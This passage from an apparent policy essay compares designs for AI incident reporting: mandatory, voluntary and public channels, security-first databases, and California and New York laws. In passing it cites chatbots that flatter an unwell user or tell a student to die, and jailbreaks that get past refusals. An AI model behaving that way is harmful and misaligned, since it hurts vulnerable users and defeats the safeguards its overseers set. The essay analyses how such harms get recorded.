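CSET recommends a hybrid system with three channels. Companies would have to report certain incidents, organisations and individuals could report others voluntarily, and the public, journalists and watchdogs could use a separate, accessible channel. An independent agency would investigate the most significant cases. CSET bases the proposal partly on American healthcare, where voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not easily compare.

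Public reporting may be more useful than California's half-hearted version suggests. Wei and Heim reviewed nine industries with established reporting systems and cite evidence that letting the public report to regulators has improved product safety. This works especially well if the regulator can act on the reports. They also point to pesticides, where farm workers, doctors and poison control centres each know about different harms. Knowledge of chatbot harms is probably similarly spread among users, families, doctors and schools.

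But a hybrid system can't easily use one channel for everything. Wei and Heim warn that people are less willing to report their own mistakes to an agency that might fine them. In aviation, the safety regulator gave its voluntary reporting system to NASA, which does not regulate airlines and can protect reporters' anonymity. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) similarly proposes a mandatory federal database alongside an anonymous channel for engineers and whistleblowers. Such a channel would help people learn from failures, but anonymous accounts are a poor basis for punishing a company.

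McGregor recommends that governments start with security incidents. Governments already collect information about software flaws, and companies cooperate because one firm's warning can protect another. Accident records are politically harder to collect because people could use them to sue. McGregor also argues that misuse can count as a security incident if a model answers a request it was supposed to refuse. On that view, a security database could include successful jailbreaks.

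This is probably the easiest system to set up, but it puts off recording the harms that matter most to many of the people who compile public records. When a chatbot flatters an unwell user or tells a student to die, there may be no attacker and no forbidden request. Although nothing guarantees it, McGregor hopes that governments will broaden their collections once they have the capacity, and praises H.R. 9333 for leaving room for this.

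In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that a sweeping reporting duty would burden companies and produce information of little use. He prefers to focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities, and he warns that reports could lead to lawsuits. The Future Society, a non-profit group, replies in the same article that companies which take part in safety monitoring would have evidence that they had acted responsibly.

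Thierer's concern about useless data is reasonable. The OECD's monitor shows how quickly an automated collection can fill with duplicates and general warnings, and a law that required a report of every wrong answer would be worse. But the state laws are already close to the narrow approach he recommends. California doesn't require developers to report even most cases in which a single user dies or is seriously injured, which is a much higher bar than a wrong answer.

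The Frontier Model Forum objects that short deadlines may not leave time for thorough analysis. New York's 72-hour deadline may well be too short to find the cause of a complicated fault, but the full explanation could come after the first notice. California allows developers to correct or expand their reports later, which would help with faults as hard to trace as the Claude Code bug.

### What confidential reports could add

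An official report could supply the technical detail missing from most public entries, including the company's own view of the cause, and cover events that outsiders never see. Even a brief notice would give officials a reason to ask questions, and a company that ignored the law would risk a penalty. Officials would then act as what Mark Bovens calls a forum, with some power over the company.

The public would see little of this information. California's annual report may show how many incidents officials reviewed, but it won't let a customer compare two companies or a researcher check an explanation. AIID entries, by contrast, usually name those allegedly responsible and link to evidence that anyone can read.

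Public records could also make the laws work better. California's 15-day reporting period begins when a developer discovers an incident, and a well-documented public account makes it harder for the developer to claim it didn't know. Officials could compare press reports and public submissions with what companies have told them, and ask about anything missing. Outsiders can't make that comparison because they don't know which incidents the companies reported.
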